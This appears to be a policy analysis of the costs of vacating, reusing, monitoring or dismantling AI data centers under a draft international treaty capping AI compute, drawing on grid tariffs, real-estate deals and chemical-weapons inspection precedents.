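For *cloud computing*, suppose the owner installs 20 MW of ordinary servers. At 15 kW a rack, that takes about 1,300 racks, an optimistic number because it is twice as many as before. Suppose also that tenants buy their own electricity and pay rent of $100 per kW a month, or $24 million a year in total. That rate is about a quarter less than the original landlord needed to recover its investment. Conversion costs $60 million. If the owner also had to buy backup equipment, it could cost up to $70 million more, which would make the project a clear loss.

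*Scientific computing* suits the building best. Donnellan and colleagues find that operators install racks above 50 kW mainly for scientific computing and training AI models. Weather and engineering simulations can also run far from the people who use them. Japan's Fugaku, one of the largest supercomputers built without AI chips, draws about 30 MW. A machine that size would bring in $36 million a year at the same rent, and the example assumes that adapting the cooling and power connections costs $15 million. But MIRI's draft treaty covers any set of chips with enough computing capacity, so the tenant would first have to check that its processors are allowed.

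*Cryptocurrency mining* needs hardly any conversion. Miners don't even need backup power, according to Bisnow. They measure income by the "hashprice," the daily revenue from one petahash (a quadrillion guesses) per second of computing. The hashprice was about $25.70 on November 30, 2026 (CoinLab, *Bitcoin hashprice explained*). Six days later it was at a record low of under $20 (Belov, 2026, *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*).

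Assuming it uses 15 joules per trillion guesses, an efficient mining machine needs 0.36 MWh a day for each petahash per second. At a hashprice of $20, it earns about $56 per MWh. A site using 700,000 MWh a year would take in $39 million. It would spend $31.5 million on electricity at $45 per MWh, $24.4 million on grid charges and an assumed $5 million on other operating costs. It would therefore lose $22 million a year, not counting the cost of the machines, and would still lose money at a hashprice of $25.70 and an electricity price of $36 per MWh.

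Mining might be worthwhile for an owner who owed GS-5's minimum charges anyway. At those more favorable prices, the owner would be $13 million a year better off mining than leaving the site empty, before the cost of the machines. So a few vacated sites might host miners for a while, even though no miner would build there from scratch.

*Manufacturing* mainly uses the land and the building's shell. A factory renting an assumed 300,000 square feet at $10 per square foot would pay the owner $3 million a year, and stripping out the interior might cost $12 million. The factory would pay its own bills, and paying its share of the substation's cost would help the utility more than its rent would help the owner.

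A manufacturer that needs a lot of electricity would use more of the connection, but often can't afford the power. *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of Bloomberg reporting, cites an industrial research center's estimate that a new American aluminum smelter needs power at about $40 per MWh for decades. Data centers can operate at about $115. Wholesale power at $36 per MWh would be cheap enough for the smelter, but the site's grid charges would add $35, bringing the total to $71.

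*Batteries* charge when power is cheap and sell it back when it is expensive. Suppose a 100 MW battery that runs for four hours costs $110 million, including $10 million for equipment to export power. If PJM credited half its output as capacity, the battery would earn $6 million a year at the latest auction price. One full cycle a day at a $40 margin per MWh would earn another $6 million. The battery would need a margin of about $82 to break even in ten years. At $40, it would lose money even over 15 years.

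The next table puts these assumptions into the formula. For computing, it uses KPMG's costs for a 30 MW site and grid charges of $244 per kilowatt a year.

| Use | Yearly income ($ million) | Operating cost ($ million) | Grid charges ($ million) | Conversion ($ million) | Value over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, 20 MW of servers | 24 | 7 | 6.1 | 60 | $20 million |
| Scientific computing, 30 MW | 36 | 7 | 9.2 | 15 | $131 million |
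| Mining, 100 MW | 39 | 37 | 24.4 | Machines not included | Loses $22 million a year |
| Factory | 3 | Tenant pays | Tenant pays | 12 | $10 million |
| Battery, 100 MW | 12 | 2 | 1 | 110 | Loses $45 million |

The owner would also still have the land after ten years and could sell any equipment the tenant didn't need. Adding the value of both, at the break-up prices assumed earlier, raises the total to about $229 million for scientific computing, $142 million for the factory and $130 million for cloud servers. The factory and cloud totals are too close to the $137 million from a break-up sale to tell which option would bring in more. A scientific tenant would cut the stranded cost from $608 million to about $516 million.

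### The grid connection as an asset

Some buyers want a site's power more than its building. In August 2026, Core Scientific, a company moving from Bitcoin mining to AI data centers, paid $444 million for a site in Muskogee, Oklahoma. The purchase included 40 acres, a substation and contracts for 440 MW of power (Nordqvist, 2026, *Core Scientific pays $444 million for 440MW Oklahoma power position*). The seller kept the mining business. Milbank (2026), the seller's law firm, gives the same price and capacity.

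The price is $101 million for a 100 MW site, or about $1 million per megawatt. Nordqvist warns that this is not a general market price, and the buyer still has to build the data center. The buyer expects to deliver the next 82 MW to a customer in the second half of 2027, and the mine can stay until June 2028.

JLL's *How to assess a property's data center potential* also describes a company that bought a telecom headquarters because it had a 40 MW substation. In July 2024, developers bought the former Chicago headquarters of the exchange operator Cboe for $12 million, and they later resold it for $40 million for use as a data center. Morgan Lewis' *Adaptive Reuse of Vacant Real Estate for Data Centers* (2025) gives power supply as one reason for the gain. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Gives Unloved Downtown Buildings New Life as Data Centers* (2026), a building also needs suitable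 floors, high ceilings and the right zoning.

A grid connection is valuable because it spares the buyer a wait. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay costs an AI data center more than $500 million, several times the $136 million left on the hypothetical site's shell. A buyer facing a long wait could pay more for the connection than for the building and then tear the building down. A factory or a mine, however, would earn much less than a data center from opening a year early.

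### Transferring a connection

An owner can't move a grid connection to another town, because the lines and substation serve one place. The owner can usually pass the connection to a new user at the same site, although the utility may have to agree. The simplest way is to sell the company that signed the electricity contracts, as in Muskogee. If the owner sells only the property, the buyer normally needs the utility to transfer the service contract or write a new one, and may have to post collateral. The owner can also transfer part of the obligation to another customer through capacity reassignment.

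The grid operator may want to study the new user as well. In Texas, ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025) sets a 75 MW threshold for new loads and increases at existing ones. A 30 MW factory would fall below it. Before paying for the connection, a company planning to use the full 100 MW should ask whether the grid operator will treat it as a new load or a continuation of the old one.

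Neighboring sites can also share a grid connection. In *A Texas data center will open sooner*, Spector describes a 100 MW battery near Fort Worth that its owner, Eolian, took out of service for an upgrade. During the upgrade, Eolian is lending the battery's grid connection to a data center that the developer CyrusOne is building next door. CyrusOne expects to open one to two years earlier because of this arrangement. A vacated site might make a similar deal with a growing receiving site next to it.

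Even if a site has permission to draw 100 MW from the grid, the grid operator has to study separately whether a battery there can send 100 MW back. Nearby lines may already be at capacity with power from other plants, exports can push the local voltage too high, and safety equipment set up for one-way power flow may not respond properly to a fault.

Grid contracts distinguish between drawing power and supplying it. In PJM, a customer drawing power takes transmission service, while a generator needs interconnection service. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) covers the rules for sites that need both. A standard British contract, Western Power Distribution's *EHV generation connection agreement*, sets separate limits for import and export. The Welsh Government's *Connecting on-site generation to the grid* explains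 that a battery able to export counts as generation, so its owner must apply in advance.

American grid operators can add a battery faster through surplus interconnection service, which uses spare capacity at an existing power plant. ACORE, a renewable-energy trade group, criticized PJM for effectively shutting batteries out of this process. PJM has since changed its rules, which could make up to 26 GW of capacity available, according to Energy Central's *PJM poised to add more storage following surplus interconnection reform*. A vacated site could use the process only if it had its own power plant with permission to export.

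A battery owner can also limit how much power the site exports to the grid. National Grid's *Export Limitation* describes controls that keep exports within the agreed limit by reducing the battery's output or increasing the site's demand, so the owner doesn't have to wait or pay for grid reinforcement. The battery would then mostly serve a tenant on the site, perhaps by reducing the power the tenant draws from the grid at peak times.

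### What happened at converted sites

Conversions of old data centers are usually much smaller than the hypothetical site. A former Fidelity Investments data center in Irving, Texas, had 8.5 MW of transformer capacity. The seller demolished about 35% of the interior to add warehouse space, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Data Center Converted to Mix of Warehouse and Office Space and Sold*. About half of the building was still data center and support space when Vesgro bought it for manufacturing, at an undisclosed price.

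In downtown Denver, the architecture firm Gensler and its partners turned a 1960s data center into a 12-story office building. *Designing Today's Data Centers for Tomorrow's Reuse* (Haas, 2026) reports that reusing the structure cut the carbon from construction materials by 68% compared with a new building, but gives no cost. Remote AI sites lack the downtown location that offices need.

Keeping an old data center as a data center can be easier. Bisnow reports that the developer Serverfarm added 110,000 square feet of server space at a former insurance company's site near Atlanta while the existing tenant stayed in 40% of the building. An operator that loses its AI chips but keeps some ordinary servers could try the same, although Bisnow also reports that the work is difficult while computers are running.

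Old aluminum smelters are closer to the hypothetical site in power use. Construction & Demolition Recycling reports that Century Aluminum sold its idle smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, in February 2026 for $200 million in cash and a 6.8% stake in the new venture. The buyer, TeraWulf, is turning the 750-acre site into a data center, and 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has signed a 20-year lease.

Alcoa took much longer to find a buyer for its smelter at Massena East, New York. It closed the smelter in 2014, and Bitcoin miners moved into part of it in 2018. In October 2026, Alcoa agreed to sell part of the property to a data-center company for up to $315 million, according to 凤凰网. The site can already draw up to 435 MW, and the bitcoin company NYDIG wants to expand that to 635 MW. But New York's governor had announced a moratorium on data centers in July, which froze the project, according to Marcellus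 Drilling News' *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (2026).

In both smelter deals, the buyer wanted to build a data center. A strict treaty would remove many such buyers, so the owner of a vacated site should probably expect a lower price than these.

### A hundred sites at once

If a treaty emptied 100 sites like the hypothetical one within a few months, scientific computing, the best use for a single site, would run out of tenants first. If three institutions wanted a large new machine, each owner would have about a 3% chance of hosting one. Hosting a machine is worth $92 million more than a break-up sale, so that chance would be worth less than $3 million. Keeping the plant in working order for two years would cost about $9 million.

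Ordinary cloud computing could fill more of the sites. The International Energy Agency, as reported by Nordqvist, expects data centers worldwide to use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Assuming a third of that growth comes from ordinary computing, its demand would grow by about 31 TWh each year. A hundred sites drawing 25 MW each would use at most 22 TWh a year, less than one year's growth. Many of the sites would be in the wrong places, though, and the large cloud companies would probably fill their own buildings first, leaving independent landlords to compete for the remaining tenants.

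More miners would make mining less profitable for everyone, because the Bitcoin network pays out a nearly fixed number of coins each day. The network's computing power was about 868 exahashes per second in July 2026, according to *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). With the efficient machines assumed earlier, one 100 MW mine would add 0.8% to that. A hundred such mines would add 77%, and income per machine would fall by more than 40% unless other miners shut down. The article also reports that mining companies are redirecting their power to AI, so some of them could end up owning vacated sites.

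The markets for batteries and factory space are already crowded. Spector reports that companies have added 15 GW of storage in Texas since 2021 and that a glut has sharply reduced income from some grid services. Ofgem's *Connections reform and battery capacity update* describes an oversupply of batteries in Britain's connection queue. Manufacturers looking for space may prefer one of North America's idle electric-vehicle and battery factories, which their owners are trying to repurpose, according to Huang (2026) in *AI data centers give idle EV battery capacity a second life*.

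Even in the current boom, selling industrial sites with power takes time. Alcoa expects to raise $500 million to $1 billion from ten American sites over five years, an average of $50 million to $100 million a site, and Aluminum Market Update reports that some of the money may come through joint ventures and staged payments. PJM attributes nearly all of its forecast growth in demand to data centers, so a strict treaty would shorten the line for grid connections just as a hundred more sites with power came up for sale. If that halved the price of the hypothetical site's land, the stranded cost from a break-up sale would rise from $608 million to about $641 million.

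## Turning a site into a monitored facility, or checking that it stays empty

MIRI's draft treaty would probably allow the chips to stay at the 100 MW site, in which case the owner would not need a new use for it. The owner therefore has a good reason to find out what inspectors would need. If the chips are removed, inspectors have to check that nobody brings them back.

### Fitting out a monitored facility

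The work starts with a register of chips. Scher and colleagues propose that each state list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every covered cluster, and the equipment that connects them, and update the list at least every 90 days. The hypothetical site has 640 racks with 72 chips each, so its entry would cover about 46,000 chips. Assuming one inspector needs half an hour to check a rack, a team of four could count the whole site in two weeks.

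After that, inspectors could check a random sample of racks. Their chance of noticing a gap is roughly:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of racks checked)^(number of racks missing)

Inspectors who check a quarter of the site have a 94% chance of finding at least one gap if ten racks are missing, but only a 25% chance if one is missing. A single rack of 72 current Nvidia chips is too large to keep at an undeclared site, so inspectors would also need cameras and seals that show whether anyone has moved a rack since the last count. MIRI thinks inspectors could start counting chips, checking them for tampering and installing cameras almost immediately, because this needs no new technology.

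Inspectors may also watch any transfer of chips. Broken chips count as working chips until the technical agency certifies their destruction, so the site needs locked storage for them. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh, and sometimes x-ray, large vehicles leaving former missile factories. Inspectors could check vehicles at a data center's loading dock in the same way.

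Nobody appears to have published a price for all this, so the costs below are assumptions for the 100 MW site.

| Addition | Purpose | Cost to install (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Records each chip and its location | $1 million |
| Controlled access | One gate for people and one dock for equipment, with scales and an x-ray machine | $4 million |
| Space for inspectors | Offices and a secure room for testing suspect chips | $2 million |
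| Cameras and seals | Show whether anyone has opened or moved a rack | $3 million |
| Power, heat and network sensors | Help distinguish permitted work from prohibited training | $4 million |
| Locked storage | Holds broken chips until their certified destruction | $1 million |

Staffing is easier to estimate. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, keeps inspectors at every plant while it is destroying chemical weapons. Its *Summary of Verification Activities in 2010* (2011) reports 13,932 inspector-days at 12 such plants. That is about 1,160 per plant, or an average of about three inspectors on site each day. American nuclear power plants, which Scher and colleagues also cite as a precedent, each have two resident inspectors.

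Three inspectors would cost $1.7 million a year, assuming $1,500 per inspector-day. Doubling the guard posts would add $1.3 million a year at KPMG's prices. Over ten years, the staff would cost $22 million in present value, and equipment would bring the total to $37 million. Even if the equipment cost ten times as much as assumed, monitoring the site would cost less than a third of the $608 million stranded in a break-up sale.

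This comparison leaves out the effect on the owner's income. The agency could limit the speed of the chips or of the connections between them, which would make the site less useful to its customers. If the agency decided it could not verify how the chips were being used, the operator would have to switch them off. The owner would then have to pay for monitoring while earning nothing from the chips.

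The agency also has a reason to prefer fewer, larger facilities because it would need fewer inspectors. Keeping three inspectors at each of the 99 data centers in Epoch AI's database would take about 115,000 inspector-days a year, more than six times as many as the OPCW used for all its inspections in 2010. If each inspector worked 200 days a year, the agency would need about 575 of them.

The best candidates for monitoring are large sites that hold only AI chips and have a single operator. They are hard to hide because their size and power use are visible from outside. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every facility within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A site with spare power and floor space could take in chips from elsewhere. A building shared by dozens of tenants would be a poor choice because inspectors would have to control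 access for every tenant. For military and intelligence sites, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors, although other states might trust those sites less.

### Keeping AI chips apart from other computers

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, states would "aim to avoid" keeping AI chips in the same facility as other computers, except those that support the AI chips. They say that mixing them might make it harder to verify what the chips are doing. They compare the rule to the 1991 START treaty's ban on keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites.

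Suppose a monitored facility also holds 20 MW of ordinary servers whose power use varies by 10% during the day. That variation is 2 MW, as much as 16 AI racks with 1,152 chips use. An inspector who saw only the building's total power use could not tell whether the ordinary servers were busy or someone had switched on another 16 AI racks.

But the notes to the draft and those on If Anyone Builds It say that separation is "not strictly necessary" and may not be desirable. Many data centers already house both kinds of computer, and separating them could be more trouble than monitoring them together.

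For the owner, the rule mainly matters when a site loses only some of its chips. If the 100 MW site kept half of them, it would have 40 MW of IT power free. A strict reading of the rule would stop the owner from renting that space for cloud servers or for a scientific computer, the most valuable new use in the earlier example. The owner could still rent the space to a factory, and could use a completely vacated site for ordinary computing because the rule covers only declared facilities.

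Separate meters, network connections and loading docks would solve much of the problem. The definitions in Article II leave unclear whether two buildings on one campus count as one facility. Negotiators could settle this by allowing ordinary computers in any building that inspectors can meter separately.

### What inspectors can observe at an empty site

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a working data center is hard to disguise. The next table compares three states of the hypothetical site. It assumes that lights, pumps and heating in the empty building use less than 1 MW, and that a truck carries ten racks.

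| Signal | Empty | Refilled with AI chips | Used for scientific computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Less than 1 MW | Up to 100 MW | About 30 MW |
| Heat rejection | Cooling towers mostly off | Towers running | Some towers running |
| Deliveries | Spare parts and fuel | 64 truckloads of racks | Many truckloads of racks |
| Network traffic | Almost none | Heavy when serving users, perhaps light during training | Varies with the work |

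Inspectors could easily tell the first two apart, even from outside, because utility meters would show the power draw and satellites can detect heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would use 8 to 13 MW of IT power at Epoch AI's ratios.

Smaller violations are much harder to detect. A cluster just above the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents needs only 13 to 20 kW, about as much as 10 to 15 homes. At an otherwise empty site, that would be indistinguishable from the power used by pumps and lights. But someone hiding a cluster this small would hardly need a former data center, because an office building would do.

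The third column of the table raises a more serious problem. A scientific computer may have dense, liquid-cooled racks and run at full power for weeks, much as AI chips do during training. Its 30 MW could power roughly 24,000 to 37,000 H100-equivalents. Cryptocurrency mines draw steady power too. MIRI suggests that inspectors could study samples to learn which patterns of power and network use go with harmless work, but warns that such indirect methods are hard to protect against deliberate cheating. Inspectors would therefore have to go inside and look at the processors. Even finding an AI chip would not prove a violation, because the draft lets anyone keep a small number.

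Bitcoin miners returned to China after the 2021 ban, which suggests that inspectors would need to keep revisiting vacated data centers. The draft's rules for consolidation and monitoring provide for oversight of a chip factory that closes or changes its use, but not for routine visits to a data center that has lost its chips. Inspectors there would have to rely on intelligence and on challenge inspections, which a state requests when it suspects another of cheating. The Executive Council approves these inspections, and its decisions generally need the agreement of both the United States and China.

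The Chemical Weapons Convention makes challenge inspections much harder to block, because stopping one takes a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council, but no state has ever requested one, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Negotiators should therefore ask for routine visits to vacated sites, which a state can accept without anyone accusing it of cheating.

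### Preserving the site or making it hard to refill

Keeping the power and cooling plant in working order preserves most of the site's value, but a government that abandoned the agreement could refill the site with chips within weeks. Dismantling the plant would slow that government down but destroy most of the value the owner has left.

The table shows estimates of both effects for the hypothetical site. The losses come from earlier examples, except where marked. The times apply if each step follows the ones above it and the government has chips ready to install.

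| Step | Loss to the owner or utility | Time to refill the site |
|---|---|---|
| Seal the halls but maintain the plant | $12 million a year in upkeep | 1 to 3 months (assumed) |
| Remove power equipment that fits only AI racks | $15 million | 6 to 12 months (assumed) |
| Sell the transformers, generators and cooling plant | About $300 million, compared with selling the site whole | 16 to 26 months |
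| Disconnect the site and remove the substation | About $53 million more | 3 to 11 years |
| Demolish the shell | $15 million more (assumed) | Still 3 to 11 years |

Removing the specialized power equipment gives the best return, because the owner would soon have replaced it anyway. Selling the main plant costs about twenty times as much and might add only a year. The $53 million cost of removing the substation is half the land's value plus the $20 million a factory might have paid toward it.

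Demolishing the building would not lengthen the delay, because a government could rebuild the shell in two to three years while it waited for the grid connection. Demolition might reassure the public, but a negotiator should not count it as extra security.

The longer delays are also less certain than they look, because they are based on how long commercial customers wait today. A government in a hurry could take transformers from other projects or put gas turbines beside the building, as xAI did in Memphis. Bringing in a factory could make the site harder to refill and cost less than dismantling it. If the factory used the building and its grid connection, the government would have to evict it before refilling the site. But the owner would earn far more from scientific computing, which would leave a powered and cooled hall ready for AI chips.

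The value of this delay depends on where the chips are. A government that broke the agreement could expel the inspectors from a receiving site, where the chips already have power and cooling. Destroying vacated sites would not prevent that, but it would make it harder to use chips that inspectors had never found. It would also make it harder to move chips from a receiving site into many buildings, where other states would have more trouble disabling them.

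Scher and colleagues consider whether to destroy the chips themselves. Doing so would lengthen the "breakout time," the time someone would need to build superintelligence after deciding to try, but they do not think the benefit is clearly worth the cost. Destroying the buildings seems even harder to justify, since they are useless for AI without chips. But the draft lets companies keep making AI chips, so the supply available to refill empty sites could grow unless the Executive Council used its power to limit production.

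An owner should also check the draft's definitions, because Article II counts power supplies and cooling equipment as "AI hardware." The consolidation clause applies only to chips, but a later rule about AI hardware could force the owner to remove equipment it had expected to keep.

### How chemical weapons plants were closed or converted

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also covered buildings that had lost their purpose. It required states to close their weapons plants within 90 days and destroy them within ten years, and allowed conversion only as an exception.

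Closing a chemical weapons plant meant disconnecting its equipment, blocking its pipes and cutting off access for heavy transport. The state could do safety maintenance but not replace process equipment. Inspectors placed seals on the equipment and could visit up to four times a year with 48 hours' notice, under the rules in OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*.

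Article V of the convention, as reproduced on the website Lewik, let a state ask to convert a plant to peaceful use only in "exceptional cases of compelling need." The OPCW inspected the plant and reported on it, the Executive Council made a recommendation, and the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member state has a seat, decided. The state had to destroy all the specialized equipment and remove any special features of the buildings. The converted plant had to be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other civilian facility.

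For ten years after conversion, inspectors could enter the plant at any time, see every area and take samples, and the state had to report each year on what it was doing there. The Executive Council then decided which checks should continue. States generally paid for the destruction and the inspections.

Fourteen states declared 97 chemical weapons production plants. By August 2025, they had destroyed 74 and converted 23, according to the OPCW. Seven of the converted plants remain under monitoring, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

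Libya's two plants at Rabta show how long the process can take. In 2004, the Conference agreed that Libya could turn them into pharmaceutical factories (OPCW, *Request by the Libyan Arab Jamahiriya*, 2004). Libya had joined after the convention's deadline for conversions, so the approval required a rule change. Libya expected to finish within three years, but OPCW did not certify the conversion until 2010. Inspectors were still visiting in 2024, when they spent 25 inspector-days at the two plants (OPCW, 2025).

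The OPCW's ten inspections of production plants in 2010 took about 16 inspector-days each. At the rate assumed earlier, four routine visits of that size a year to the hypothetical site would cost about $96,000, a small fraction of the cost of keeping inspectors at a monitored facility.

The convention's test for conversion could also work for data centers, but how much the owner had to remove would depend on what kind of building the site was compared with. If the vacated site had to be no easier to fill with AI chips than an ordinary warehouse, the owner would have to remove nearly all the power and cooling equipment, at a cost of about $300 million. If the standard were an ordinary data center of the same size, removing the specialized power equipment might be enough. Negotiators should specify which kind of building to use for the comparison.

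The comparison with chemical weapons fails in two ways. Destroying the equipment in a weapons plant removed most of the danger, but chips trucked out of a data center can be trucked back in. Inspectors at a converted chemical plant can also test samples for traces of banned substances, whereas computing leaves no such residue in a building.

Approving conversions would also be a much bigger burden. The OPCW's members considered a few dozen conversions over many years, mostly of plants with a narrow purpose. A treaty might empty a hundred data centers within months, and their owners would want to rent them out quickly for ordinary computing. Requiring each owner to prove a compelling need would leave valuable buildings empty for longer. It would make more sense to let the technical agency approve common uses in advance and review only the unusual ones.

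Even thorough inspections of vacated data centers could miss chips that a state has hidden elsewhere. In Syria, for example, the OPCW verified the destruction of all declared chemical weapons but could never confirm that the declaration was complete. It also documented further chemical attacks after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The convention was also meant to be permanent, while the need to gather chips might end once inspectors can monitor them remotely. That favors removing the specialized power equipment at once and leaving the main plant in place under inspection. If remote monitoring did not work after five years, the states could then decide whether a longer delay justified destroying the rest.

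## Choosing which sites to empty, and in what order

Inspecting a large site costs far less than emptying it, but an agreement may still require some sites to close, perhaps including those with 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, whose treatment MIRI's draft leaves open. Whoever chooses the sites has to minimize this sum:

Total cost = stranded cost at emptied sites + cost of moving their chips + cost of monitoring the sites that keep chips

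The chips also have to fit, so the receiving sites need enough spare power, cooling and floor space for all the racks that arrive.

The break-up sale of the 100 MW site left $608 million stranded, or $7.6 million per MW of IT power. Moving the chips adds about $2 million per MW, or $160 million for the site, mainly because they earn no rent on the way. At the rent of $6.6 million a year per rack that Carpinelli and colleagues found, ten idle days cost about $1.4 million per MW. Packing, trucks, insurance and reinstallation might cost another $0.6 million per MW (assumed).

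Monitoring costs depend much less on a site's size than emptying costs do. Emptying a site costs about $9.6 million per MW. If monitoring a small site for ten years costs $10 million, including equipment, extra guards and one inspector a day, the two costs are equal at roughly 1 MW of IT power. That is 790 to 1,240 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's ratios, close to the MIRI draft's threshold of 1,000, below which it would move the chips. Several inputs are assumed, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that the threshold is reasonable on cost grounds.

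### Four small sites

Suppose a state has four sites in the draft's open middle band, and the technical agency tells it to close two of them.

| Site | IT power | Racks | Age of building | Electricity contract | Best reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 MW | 16 | 1 year | 13 years left | Sale for parts |
| B | 3 MW | 24 | 5 years | Operator can leave at short notice | Sale for parts |
| C | 4 MW | 100 | 10 years | 1 year left | Buyer for the whole site |
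| D | 5 MW | 40 | 5 years | 9 years left | Buyer for the whole site |

Site C has the most racks because its older chips draw only 40 kW per rack, compared with 125 kW at the other sites. Site D shares its building with other tenants, which doubles the cost of monitoring it.

The example assumes that each site cost $12 million per MW and depreciates like the 100 MW site. A sale for parts recovers 20% of the remaining value, and a buyer for the whole site pays 70%. At A and B, the utility also loses $2 million per MW on equipment that nobody else needs. The next table lists monitoring as a saving because inspectors no longer have to watch an emptied site full-time.

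| Site | Stranded cost ($ million) | Moving cost ($ million) | Monitoring avoided ($ million) | Net cost of emptying ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| B | 28 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| D | 14 | 10 | 20 | 4 |

Emptying the two largest sites would cost $10 million, compared with $40 million for the two smallest, A and B, even though the largest two hold almost twice as much computing capacity, measured by power. A is nearly new and has no buyer, so its owner would lose most of what it spent. The owner of C, one of the two largest sites, has already recovered nearly half the site's cost, and the buyer would pay most of the rest.

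Now suppose the only receiving site has 10 MW of spare power and cooling but room for just 90 racks. C alone needs 100, so the cheapest pair that fits is A and D, at $20 million. Room for another 50 racks would let the state empty C and D instead and save $10 million. But that room would cost $12 million at the 100 MW site's building cost of about $240,000 per rack, so the state should still choose A and D.

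Site D should go first, because keeping it open costs about $2 million a year in monitoring, while its stranded cost falls by less than $1 million a year. Site A can wait, because another year of use lowers its stranded cost by about as much as a year of monitoring costs.

The electricity contracts affect who pays, but not these totals. A's operator would owe enough in minimum charges to cover the utility's $4 million loss. B's operator could leave, and the utility's other customers might have to pay $6 million. A regulator concerned only with household bills would therefore want to keep B open, whatever the effect on the total.

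The ranking depends most on the reuse prospects. If someone bought all of site A and also used the utility's equipment, the site's net cost would fall from $16 million to about $1 million. The technical agency should look for buyers before it finalizes the list. It should also check whether any site needs to close, because monitoring all four would cost $20 million less than emptying A and D.

### A four-month deadline and a three-year notice period

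The draft's 120-day deadline is about 32 months shorter than the notice that Dominion's GS-5 tariff requires before a customer can reduce its contracted capacity. With enough notice, the operator of the 100 MW site could have given up 20% of its capacity by the time the chips left, or 50% if another customer took over the additional 30%. Having to keep that capacity for 32 more months costs the operator about $9 million in the first case and $24 million in the second. It would owe the rest of the minimum charges even with a longer deadline.

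Finding room for the chips is a bigger problem. The site's racks need 80 MW of IT power elsewhere. If that capacity had to be built at a receiving site, it would cost about $970 million for the same kinds of buildings and plant the chips had just left, and the grid equipment might take years to arrive.

Very large receiving sites may also cost more per megawatt to connect. Bertolacini and colleagues warn that a 1 GW campus is far more likely than a 100 MW data center to need major regional transmission upgrades. They recommend that utilities find spare grid capacity and steer data centers toward it. Governments could use the same information to choose receiving sites.

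A receiving site might also make room by moving its ordinary servers into a vacated site. That would give the vacated site a tenant and help keep AI chips apart from other computers. This swap would work best at older buildings like C, which have plenty of floor space and already cool their racks with air.

New capacity at a receiving site could also be stranded. Under the draft, the Executive Council must hold a review conference every three years, so a building started on the first day might open just as the states reconsider the rules. A state can also withdraw with 12 months' notice. Scher and colleagues would require the departing state to send its covered chips to a place abroad that the Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. Every receiving site in that country would then become a vacated site. If this happened five years after a new 80 MW hall opened, its owner would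 still have about $745 million to recover.

### Three ways to ease the deadline

How long chips can safely stay at a site depends on what they could do before they are removed. Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach 10^24 operations, the draft's limit for a training run. An appendix gives a timetable for finding the clusters and starting to monitor them.

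| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the training limit | Deadline in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Sites A to D could each reach the limit in about two to seven days, so none could safely go unwatched for 120 days. The timetable also conflicts with Article V, which requires states to consolidate even the smallest covered clusters within 120 days. Negotiators would have to decide which deadline applies.

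One option is to switch the chips off where they are until a receiving site has room. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways to do this. The operator can unplug the whole data center from its main and backup power, and inspectors can confirm this from its power draw or with thermal imaging, provided they know about any generators on the site. Or the operator can unplug only the AI servers while inspectors watch through cameras or visit. The second method lets any ordinary computers in the building keep running.

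The security objection is that the chips would still be scattered over many buildings, and someone could plug them back in within hours. Inspectors could remove the cables that link the racks and store them elsewhere. That would slow a restart but not prevent it, since a determined government could find more cables. However, a government that expelled the inspectors could also easily restart the chips at a receiving site.

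The stronger objection to switching chips off is cost. At a rent of $6.6 million a year per rack, the 100 MW site would lose about $350 million a month, so two months switched off would cost more than the $608 million break-up loss. Rents might be much lower under a treaty that restricted how people could use the chips. Even so, switching off makes sense mainly for short delays, or for chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. The utility would lose little, because the operator would still owe its minimum charges.

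Another response is to remove chips in stages, starting with the largest sites. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* suggest that states could centralize and declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, with smaller sites to follow. This would give inspectors time to build capacity and receiving sites time to expand.

Both the notes and the MIRI draft raise the objection that a slower schedule gives states more chances to hide chips and set up secret data centers. The best reply is that states could delay only the moves, and still count the chips and ban unapproved transfers from the start. The appendix would also send staff to major data centers on the first day to stop anyone from smuggling chips out. This reply is weaker for small clusters that nobody has found yet, though a short deadline for moving chips would not reveal those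 either.

The remaining response is to *monitor more sites and move fewer chips*. It is the cheapest option for all but the smallest sites, and it avoids most new construction. The objection is that inspectors would be spread thinly, and other states would have more places to disable if a government broke the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) supports part of this objection, pointing out that gathering chips in one place lets an operator cut the power to all of them from a single point, and that enforcement becomes more expensive as more actors have enough chips to break the rules.

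But their analysis also provides the best reply. They expect control of declared sites to keep working as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, and the search for hidden sites to fail first, because satellites reliably detect data centers only above about 10 MW. They also estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner. An agency with a limited budget would probably gain more security by searching for those chips than by paying to move a few thousand that its inspectors already watch.

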